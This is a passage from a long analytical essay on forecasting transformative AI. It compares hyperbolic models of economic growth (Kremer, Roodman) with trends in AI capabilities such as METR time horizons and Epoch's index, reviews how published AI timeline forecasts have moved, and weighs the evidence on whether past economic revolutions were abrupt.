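Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe in his forecast of an infinite population, whose members, he said, would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Kremer also takes the forecast as a joke. The formula nevertheless described population well for another generation. In 1987 the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the forecast and the predicted doomsday.

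By then population was already growing more slowly than the formula required. In 1980 the formula required growth of 2.1% a year, but over the next decade population grew by 1.8% a year. It stayed above the curve only because it had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, dates the visible departure from the curve to around 2000. Anyone who watched only the size of the population would therefore have noticed the change about 20 years late. For the start of 2026 the formula gave 205 billion people, while the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

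### Why the loop broke

Kremer's explanation of the formula's failure fits better than the physics blog's, which is that the formula has no limit on resources. Population growth slowed while people were getting richer, whereas scarcity, the usual fear in 1960, should have made them poorer. Kremer's simple model assumes that population catches up with technology at once, but people can have children only so fast. If technology improves by 2% a year and α is two-thirds, population would have to grow by 6% a year to keep income at subsistence. World population has never grown by much more than 2% a year.

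Once technology improves quickly enough, income per person starts to rise. People have more surviving children as they get richer at low incomes, but fewer at high incomes, partly because of longer schooling and the greater value of parents' time. Population growth then falls. Ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer leads to a larger population.

In Jones's version of the research equation, if each doubling of technology makes the next one harder, a population of constant size makes slower and slower progress, while one that grows at a steady rate makes steady progress. Kremer found one set of parameter values that matches both growth in proportion to population in the Malthusian past and the modern period's 2% annual improvement in technology with 1% annual population growth. Because he had two unknowns and two facts to match, the agreement doesn't test the theory, but it does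 mean that the slowdown is compatible with the mechanism that drove the earlier acceleration. With the same values, halving population growth eventually halves the growth of technology, and a stable population would bring it close to zero.

### Roodman adds chance

In Kremer's regressions, a plague appears as an error in one period's growth rate. But a plague also leaves fewer people to have ideas, so it should slow growth in later periods too. Roodman's 2020 model includes this lasting effect. The growth rate of world product depends on its size, and random shocks continually raise or lower that size, which changes later growth. The model uses stochastic calculus, which financial economists also use to price stock options.

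He fitted the model to world product since 10,000 BCE and then used it to simulate history from the start. In one of 20 simulated histories, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE, while in some it had not done so by 5000 CE. The median date was 1527. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths, so the actual past looks fairly typical of the model's simulations.

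Starting from the output of 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. That range reflects how precisely the data determine the median if the equation is correct, and doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong. In the fitted model, the chance of never reaching infinity is 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it avoidable.

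Roodman also tested the model at 14 dates by fitting it only to earlier data, simulating forward, and checking where actual output fell among the simulated paths. If the model were correct, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and in 1870 and 1913 it was again above the 90th, even though by then the fitting data included some of the industrial take-off. The four results since 1990 are all at low percentiles. He concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies.

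The blow-up formula gives a rough estimate of how far recent growth has fallen below the model's prediction. Roodman's B is about 0.55, so for output to reach infinity in 2047, growth in 2019 would have to be 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or 6.5%, about double the real figure. The equation derives growth from the size of the economy alone, so it makes no allowance for decades of slower growth. Starting from the current growth rate of 3% instead of the size of the economy, with the same B, moves the date to about 2080. That delay of more than 30 years is twice the margin in Roodman's published range.

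Roodman himself also warns that new ideas take time to spread, which rules out infinite growth but not enormous growth, and that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future. When he added natural resources to a version of the model with several inputs, the take-off used up those resources and output collapsed.

### How AI could restore the loop

Roodman's simplest example shows that the loop accelerates growth only if technology grows too. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. If technology had stayed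 fixed, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Standard growth theory avoids the explosion by assuming that technology and labour grow at rates that don't depend on the economy. This is questionable for technology, since richer societies spend more on research, but it is now roughly true for labour, because higher incomes in rich countries don't lead to more workers.

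AI that could do the work of people would change this. A company with more income could buy more computers and run more AI workers on them, some of which would do research. Their discoveries would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more computers. In Kremer's terms, more output would again lead to more inventors, and factories can build computers faster than parents can raise children. A commenter on the essay *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* made a similar point, describing machines as another way for people to "replicate" now that population growth has reached a limit. Roodman likewise considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

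This gives the continuous view an advantage over Hanson's, which has no mechanism that would single out AI. Another participant put the argument to Erdil in the discussion of his essay, but he was unpersuaded. Even if AI replaced labour, he would expect one more growth regime, lasting some number of doublings before returns diminished, rather than a return to hyperbolic growth. The argument also depends on AI replacing labour almost everywhere. If some essential tasks still require people, the feedback loop is incomplete, and current growth models give different estimates of how much that would slow it.

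### One curve or several steps

Christiano objects to Hanson's extra parameters and also thinks that the steps may be an illusion. Chance alone produces periods of fast and slow growth, and the fast ones tend to last because good institutions and productive lines of technology don't disappear quickly. A historian looking back could pick out a fast period and call it a revolution. Christiano suggested sampling ten histories from Roodman's model and fitting Hanson's curves to each. He guessed that the samples would look about as step-like as the real history.

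Christiano also proposed fitting both models to the data so far at every hundred-year mark, forecasting the next century, and comparing the scores. When he had tried mixtures of exponentials, they needed completely different settings for different populations and forecast badly. Erdil answered that a staircase could manage with five parameters instead of eight, and that average accuracy was the wrong measure. He wanted to ask how likely output is to grow more than eightfold in the time its last doubling took, because anyone worried about a regime shift needs to foresee such a surge. He expected the staircase to do better at this. Christiano replied that history holds at most one example, while Erdil counted two. Neither produced a full comparison in the exchange, so the claim that randomness can produce what look like steps remains a guess, and Roodman's three high results in a row are some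 evidence against it.

Erdil's main objection was that output per person in the United States and Britain has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries, whereas hyperbolic growth should have accelerated. Christiano thought Erdil overstated this constancy. By the figures he cited, British output per person went from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, which is growth of 0.8% a year in the first century and 1.6% in the second. He accepted that a hyperbolic model would have predicted a fourfold speed-up instead of a twofold one, and that the slowdown since 1960 fits the model even less well. He attributed much of the shortfall to low fertility.

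That answer works. Steady growth per person is strong evidence against a hyperbola in output alone, but much weaker evidence against Kremer's full model, in which growth stops accelerating once people stop having more children as their incomes rise. However, the full model needs extra parameters for the change in fertility and for how much harder ideas become to find, so its supporters can no longer claim that it is as simple as a three-parameter curve.

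Christiano pointed to estimates that the British economy was already growing by 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, several times the usual rate for a farming economy, before growth rose to about 2%. Erdil agreed that this favoured a smoother acceleration and said the picture was less clear than he had thought.

### When the next acceleration would come

On this view, faster growth would not require an unprecedented event. Growth has usually sped up as the economy became larger, and the slowdown of the last half-century is the exception that needs explaining. Christiano would give each doubling of output a significant chance of bringing acceleration, lowered somewhat because the slowdown has lasted for decades. His overall position on an imminent take-off is "maybe, maybe not", which is still quite different from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

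The 2047 date is much less certain than it looks. It depends on B, on whether the starting point is the size of the economy or its current growth rate, and on luck, which in Roodman's simulations shifted the take-off by thousands of years. It also depends on whether the loop is working. If Kremer is right about fertility, the old curve stopped applying some decades ago, and extending it gives no date. Acceleration would resume only when AI could replace enough labour to close the loop, and the population record contains no information about when that will be.

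Roodman responds to this uncertainty by mixing forecasts instead of choosing one. He starts from the conventional expectation of slow growth and gives some weight to the hyperbola. Even a tiny weight noticeably raises the odds of extreme outcomes, while the most likely future stays close to the conventional forecast.

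## The case for forecasting AI from its own trends

Hanson and Roodman look to the record of world output for the next change in growth, but AI has hardly affected that record so far. Someone who already thinks AI would cause the change can measure AI instead. Erdil's observer in 1400 had no data that pointed to industrialization. Today, researchers test many new AI systems soon after release, and the results have followed fairly regular trends for several years. If those trends continue, they may be a far better guide to the date of the transition than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which were thousands of years apart.

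People who prefer to forecast AI from its own trends often call its progress gradual. Some mean that AI capabilities rise along a smooth curve, even if it is steep. Others mean that AI changes the economy slowly, because firms and institutions take decades to adopt a new technology. Either claim could be true without the other. AI could improve smoothly and still transform the economy within a few years, or it could improve in sudden jumps that most businesses take decades to use.

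### Measuring AI in human working time

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The trend tracks the 50% time horizon, a measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has called this measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

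METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/k), which is shorter but grows at the same rate as long as k stays the same.

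A system with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The hours measure how long a task takes someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, not how long the system works alone. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

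In January 2026 METR published a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the set of tasks and the starting year. The figures are from METR (2026), except for the last column, which is calculated from them.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
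| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row hardly changes because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other two rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Later readings lie between the extremes. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo 2026), the AI Futures Project's two lead forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. Doubling every four months means an eightfold rise each year.

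### Why an uncertain trend can still give a narrow date

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Reaching tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings. At four months each, AI would complete such tasks by the summer of 2028. The 12-hour estimate is imprecise, but the trend is so steep that this makes little difference to the date. Starting from either end of the 95% range moves it only to late 2027 or the end of 2028. Starting from 12 hours but using the 89-day or 196-day doubling time gives late 2027 or early 2030.

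Erdil's analyses of the agricultural and industrial revolutions gave medians of 140 years or more. Even if the trend in AI time horizons slowed by half, it would constrain the date of transformative AI far more tightly than economic history can.

People can also measure the trend's inputs separately. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Anyone who expects the trend to break can name the input they think will run short and check whether it does.

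Genewein and colleagues warn that errors compound so fast under exponential growth that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions. This is a stronger objection to forecasting how capable AI will be in a given year than to forecasting when it will reach a given level. If effective computing power grows 12-fold a year instead of 8-fold, the gap after five years is a factor of 7.6, but 10-fold annual growth would cover that gap in less than a year.

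Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how well this works in practice. She predicted the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, she judged these numbers much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She had the direction right, and her error in time was probably months rather than decades.

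METR's tasks could not show how far off she was. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 tasks in the January set took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them.

### Two changes of slope

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model assigns each AI system an ability and each test a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. Epoch can compare two systems that never took the same test by using results from other systems that link them. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

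Epoch estimates that the score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier rate near 8 points a year. Extending the earlier trend to September 2026 would have given a score about 17 points too low, or about 14 months of progress at the newer rate. The speedup coincided with the spread of models that reason at length before they answer.

A second change may have come in October 2025, this time in an index that Anthropic keeps for its own models. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and published their findings on 5 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the index had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29. METR's central estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give estimates from 1.1 (almost no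 change) to 2.9.

METR guesses that about 80% of the extra speed now comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make later progress look like an acceleration.

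It is also unclear whether the index changed slope or jumped. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos with no change in the trend, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and finds a good fit. With so few models, the data can't distinguish a jump from a change in slope, much as 54 guesses about ancient output can't distinguish steps from a hyperbola.

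Changes of slope are a bigger problem for this kind of forecasting than noisy measurements. The April 2024 change was not visible in the earlier index scores, and thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. So something similar to the third premise of the argument for jumps, that the old trend does not give the date of the next jump, holds here on a scale of months. The consequences have been much milder, though, since a forecaster who missed the 2024 change entirely would have been about a year late by September 2026.

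### When a test score leaps

Scores on single tests can look far more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but when the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

How sudden this was depends on the scale. In percentage points, progress was more than three times as fast between July and September as between March and July. Statisticians often convert percentages to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), because a score near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale the three results are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. They rise by about 1.1 a month in the first interval and 1.0 a month in the second, so the line is nearly straight. Three points can't establish a trend, but they show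 that a score can leap without a similar leap in the underlying ability. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with an interface that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

Neither log-odds nor percentages are the true scale of ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units like a thermometer's, where each degree means the same amount of heating. A higher score can show that one system is better than another, but not how much better. If he is right, whether capabilities rise smoothly depends on the measure. That weakens any comparison with the smoothness of economic growth, but it affects forecasts of specific events less. Forecasters can still use METR's time horizon to predict when AI will complete month-long software tasks, even if going from one hour to two is not the same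 improvement as going from one week to two.

### How often other technologies have jumped

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts studied how common sudden progress is in technology generally. Its researchers collected suggested examples of abrupt advances and gathered data on nearly 40 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and an invention added 100 units at once, the jump counted as 100 years.

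Ten events clearly passed that 100-year mark, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, and a ceramic that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than earlier materials. Large jumps do happen, but a random sample of technologies would have contained fewer, because the researchers looked for trends that people already suspected of jumping. Some of the records were also by-products. The Paris Gun of 1918 sent shells higher than any earlier machine had reached, but its makers were trying to shell a city. AI developers put enormous effort into the abilities that the main tests measure, which probably makes a jump of that kind less likely.

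By AI Impacts' method, AI progress has been smooth. A jump equal to ten years of progress would be about 150 points on Epoch's index, and GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are only 41 points apart. But a jump of a given number of years is much larger when the trend is steep. If time horizons double every four months, a one-year jump multiplies them by eight, yet it would barely register by this method.

### Tests and real research

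Most work, unlike the tasks in these measures, does not have answers that a computer can check. METR tried to address this in an update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The systems were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

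OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

METR's formula can convert these percentages into a time horizon. If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This horizon is far below the 16 hours at which METR's measurements became unreliable in the spring, but it doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's trend. Each estimate depends on only two numbers, so the result is only a rough indication.

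If real work always lagged the tests by the same factor, the correction would be a fixed delay. For a sevenfold gap, that delay is 2.8 doublings, or about 11 months. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is growing. He finds that, at 80% success, the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A growing gap would push the date back further every month, and a few months of data from one company are too little to rule out a growing gap.

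Erdil made a related objection in early 2025, in an Epoch podcast with his colleague Matthew Barnett. AI had improved enormously at mathematics and programming, but he saw no clear trend to extrapolate for agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when circumstances change. His example was an AI system that needed 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game. That example is dated, and OpenAI's figures now show a trend for independent work. His wider point still partly holds, because the abilities with the best data are the ones that are easiest to test.

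### Why the economy might change slowly anyway

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even if capabilities keep rising as the charts suggest, the economic effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products from it, and the slower process in which people and organisations adopt those products and reorganise around them. Better AI models directly speed up only the first stage. When factories switched from steam to electricity, owners gained little from replacing one large engine with one large motor. The big gains came some 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned buildings and work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still in hospitals and other places where errors are dangerous.

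Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is a "normal" technology is more about how fast AI changes things and how much control people keep than about how large the change eventually is. Genewein and colleagues describe the view as one on which AI has no larger effect than the internet or smartphones, but Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity as a normal technology, so the term doesn't rule out a major effect.

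Crawford's 2024 essay *Big tech transitions are slow* uses the steam engine as its historical example. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712, but it burned so much coal that it was useful mainly for pumping water out of mines. Factories needed engines with smooth rotary motion, and railways needed small, powerful ones, so engineers had to solve new problems for each use. Steam took well over a century to spread through the economy, which supports Crawford's expectation that AI will need decades in most sectors.

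The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with earlier revolutions is that AI might itself help workplaces adapt to it, whereas a steam engine could not redesign a factory. Costs are also falling much faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost no more than about $250,000 in six years. Lower costs don't remove the need for hospital trials or new laws, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise those delays.

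Adoption could also be slow in most of the economy but very fast in AI research, where the developers are their own customers. By October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals and factories will adopt AI slowly, even if AI companies use it to speed up their own work within months. AI could then cross Ord's threshold for transformative AI, which concerns the pace of science and the power to take over, long before world product changes.

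Erdil and Barnett distinguish between when AI will be able to support 30% annual growth and when that growth will happen. In 2025, Barnett's median estimate for AI with that capability was 10 to 15 years away or less, but he was only 70–80% sure that it would produce the growth. His median for the growth itself was therefore about 20 years away or slightly more. The remaining 20–30% accounts for obstacles outside the AI systems, such as essential tasks that are hard to automate.

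### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts range from next year to the next century, but they are forecasts of different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher, which it defines roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than replace its AI researchers with the best people in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts, and a group of forecasters with outstanding records, about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

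Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two popular questions about when general AI will arrive. One is about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a few tests of language, school mathematics and video games. The other is stricter and also requires the AI to assemble a complicated model car. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately about machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

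| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals | 2050 (experts), 2047 (forecasters) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
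| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures date on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The institute's dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which its median panellist considers 80% likely. The panel therefore gives only about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, and the chance would reach 50% some time after that.

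The last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the second event should not come decades after the first. The answers evidently depend a good deal on how the question is asked, which is a reason to give little weight to the exact year in any large survey of this kind, including earlier and later editions of this one.

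### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts' median date for every task was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. The median date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116 between 2022 and 2023. On Metaculus, the date for the stricter kind of general AI was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved up to 2031 by December 2024, according to Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), a review for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. By July 2026 it was slightly later, at October 2032.

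The Forecasting Research Institute has documented clear cases of forecasters underestimating AI progress. In its 2022 tournament, forecasters with outstanding records gave a 2.3% chance, and subject experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Erdil shortened his estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job from 40 years in 2023 to 30 in early 2025, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected.

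The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later at the end of 2025, then earlier in every update of 2026. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder (AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human programmers) went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, every author expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

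Christiano's view shifted even more. In the debate with Erdil, his view on whether a take-off was imminent was "maybe, maybe not". In November 2026, he saw a reasonable chance that within six months either a disaster would kill a very large number of people or the government would be overthrown, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Expecting an overthrow that soon remains an outlier view, and even most people who worry about such extreme risks think they are more likely a few years away than a few months.

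### Do moving forecasts mean an unpredictable date?

A good forecast changes when evidence arrives, so revising a forecast every few months does not show that the forecaster knows nothing. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, the squared changes between a starting probability p and the final answer add up, on average, to p × (1 − p). For an event that starts at 50%, this total is 0.25, and a move from 50% to 80% accounts for only 0.09 of it. One large revision is therefore no sign of incompetence, although repeated large swings in both directions would be. The record contains few such swings.

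More commonly, forecasters have revised their dates earlier several times in a row. A calibrated forecaster should not be able to guess the direction of the next revision, so a long run suggests that many people were too slow to react. Barnett asked Erdil why, given this, he did not "update all the way" to a much shorter forecast. Erdil answered that he had not revised often enough to show a bias. That is a reasonable answer for one person, but the surveys, the tournament and Metaculus before 2025 all erred or moved the same way. Forecasters can correct a consistent error of this kind, so it is poor evidence that the date is unknowable.

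The November revision is harder to excuse. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, but less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. Either the model was badly overconfident, or the report, which is missing most of its evidence, overstates the change. They now extrapolate in several ways, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods use the same recent data from Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the date dramatically.

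Even if the trend were perfectly regular, forecasters could still misjudge what level of performance is enough. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brought the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to an Automated Coder. If none does, extrapolating the trend would not give the date, even if the trend continued as predicted.

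## Whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden

People who expect AI to transform the economy abruptly often cite the agricultural and industrial revolutions as precedents. That argument fails if neither revolution was abrupt, though forecasters can still extrapolate AI's own trends without taking a view on either revolution.

Whether a change counts as sudden depends on what it is compared with. A change that takes 500 years is too slow for the people living through it to notice, but fast for an economy that takes 1,000 years to double. It can also be fast in one country and slow in the world as a whole, because new methods take time to spread. Researchers have six centuries of English wages, farm accounts and tax records for the industrial revolution, but only guesses about population and dated remains from archaeological sites for the agricultural revolution.

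### Farming in the archaeological record

Domestication was slow. Wild wheat drops its grain when ripe, while domesticated wheat holds it until someone threshes it. At sites in the Near East, archaeologists find both kinds across a span of well over a thousand years, so no generation of farmers would have noticed much change. This doesn't show how fast the economy changed, though, because population could have surged long after people first planted crops.

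Radiocarbon dates offer a more direct measure of population. Carbon-14 decays at a known rate after a plant or animal dies, so a laboratory can date charcoal, seeds and bones from old settlements. If a region yields much more material from one century than from an earlier one, more people probably lived there in the later century. *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel's 2020 review, collects studies of this kind, which he believed economists had not analysed before. The studies often show isolated surges in population, each within a particular millennium. In China, population may have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. Roodman, whose own model has no jumps, liked this part of the review best, because it suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations to different regions, as industry did later.

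The radiocarbon studies typically attribute each surge to the start of intensive agriculture in the region. Christiano distrusted them because in most cases people there had farmed before, and because the studies do not explain why growth took off when it did. If "intensive" means only the kind of farming that came just before a surge, the explanation is circular. Garfinkel conceded that he didn't know whether it was.

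The other problem is that the amount of datable material depends on how people live as well as how many there are. Farmers who build houses and store grain probably leave more behind per person than foragers who move from camp to camp. A region that took up farming could then show a surge in remains without a matching surge in people. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are almost useless for telling jumps from continuous acceleration. He thought his other datasets probably were useless for that purpose.

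One of those other sources was genetics, but another participant in the discussion pointed out that geneticists estimate effective population size, a statistic about genetic diversity that can be far smaller than the number of people alive. It can even fall while the population grows, for instance when one tribe of farmers wipes out its neighbours and multiplies on their land. Garfinkel agreed that the genetic data are probably weak evidence about population growth. Hanson's model may have the same weakness, because its genetic estimate of 10,000 people two million years ago matches the participant's figure for the typical effective population size of humans.

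### What Garfinkel found in the population estimates

Garfinkel asked whether the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy ever since farming began, or in a single shift around the industrial revolution. Both accounts allow for faster growth after 1800, but only the first, hyperbolic growth, requires acceleration throughout the farming era. He therefore concentrated on pre-industrial data.

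Some of those data have a real basis, since ancient China and Rome took censuses, as Roodman noted in his study for Open Philanthropy. But Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Hanson (2000) relied on the same estimates, so the best-known hyperbolic model of growth and the best-known model of growth in steps both depend on that paragraph for more than nine thousand years of data.

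When Garfinkel nevertheless fitted the hyperbolic formula to the population estimates up to 1700, he found that the exponent B lay between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, so the estimates are compatible with no acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. It barely reaches 0.5, which he considered the lowest value a hyperbolic account would need. He gave this result little weight, partly because he had modelled chance more simply than Roodman had and partly because the population estimates were so poor.

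Garfinkel concluded that history offers very little empirical support for hyperbolic growth. He acknowledged that the data are also too poor to confirm that growth sped up in distinct steps. He claimed only that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth does, and that researchers are largely ignorant about growth before industrialization.

He also doubted that new ideas had driven most of the growth. Based on his reading about China between the years 200 and 1800, he thought much of the growth there came from new crops, such as fast-ripening rice from Champa in what is now Vietnam, and from terraced hills, drained marshes and wider markets. He thought better machines and techniques contributed much less. Roodman replied that economists use "technology" for anything that gets more output from the same inputs, including institutions, and that a larger population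 also tries out more institutions. This answers the objection to Kremer's theory, but such a broad definition also makes the theory harder to test.

### What remains without the bad data

Christiano accepted that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very unreliable, and calculated how much depends on them. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown by a factor of 5^(10,000 ÷ 1,700), or about 13,000, over the previous 10,000 years. The world would then have had only about ten thousand people in 10,000 BC. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up at some point in between.

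But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the growth factor for the previous 10,000 years at the same rate falls to 2^(10,000 ÷ 1,500), or about 100. Counting back from Kremer's 420 million people in 1500 gives 210 million in the year 1 and 2.1 million in 10,000 BC, compared with the usual estimate of 4 million for 10,000 BC. Errors of a factor of two or less in the estimates for these two earlier dates, which would be modest for population figures this old, would therefore remove any sign of acceleration between the beginning of farming and 1500.

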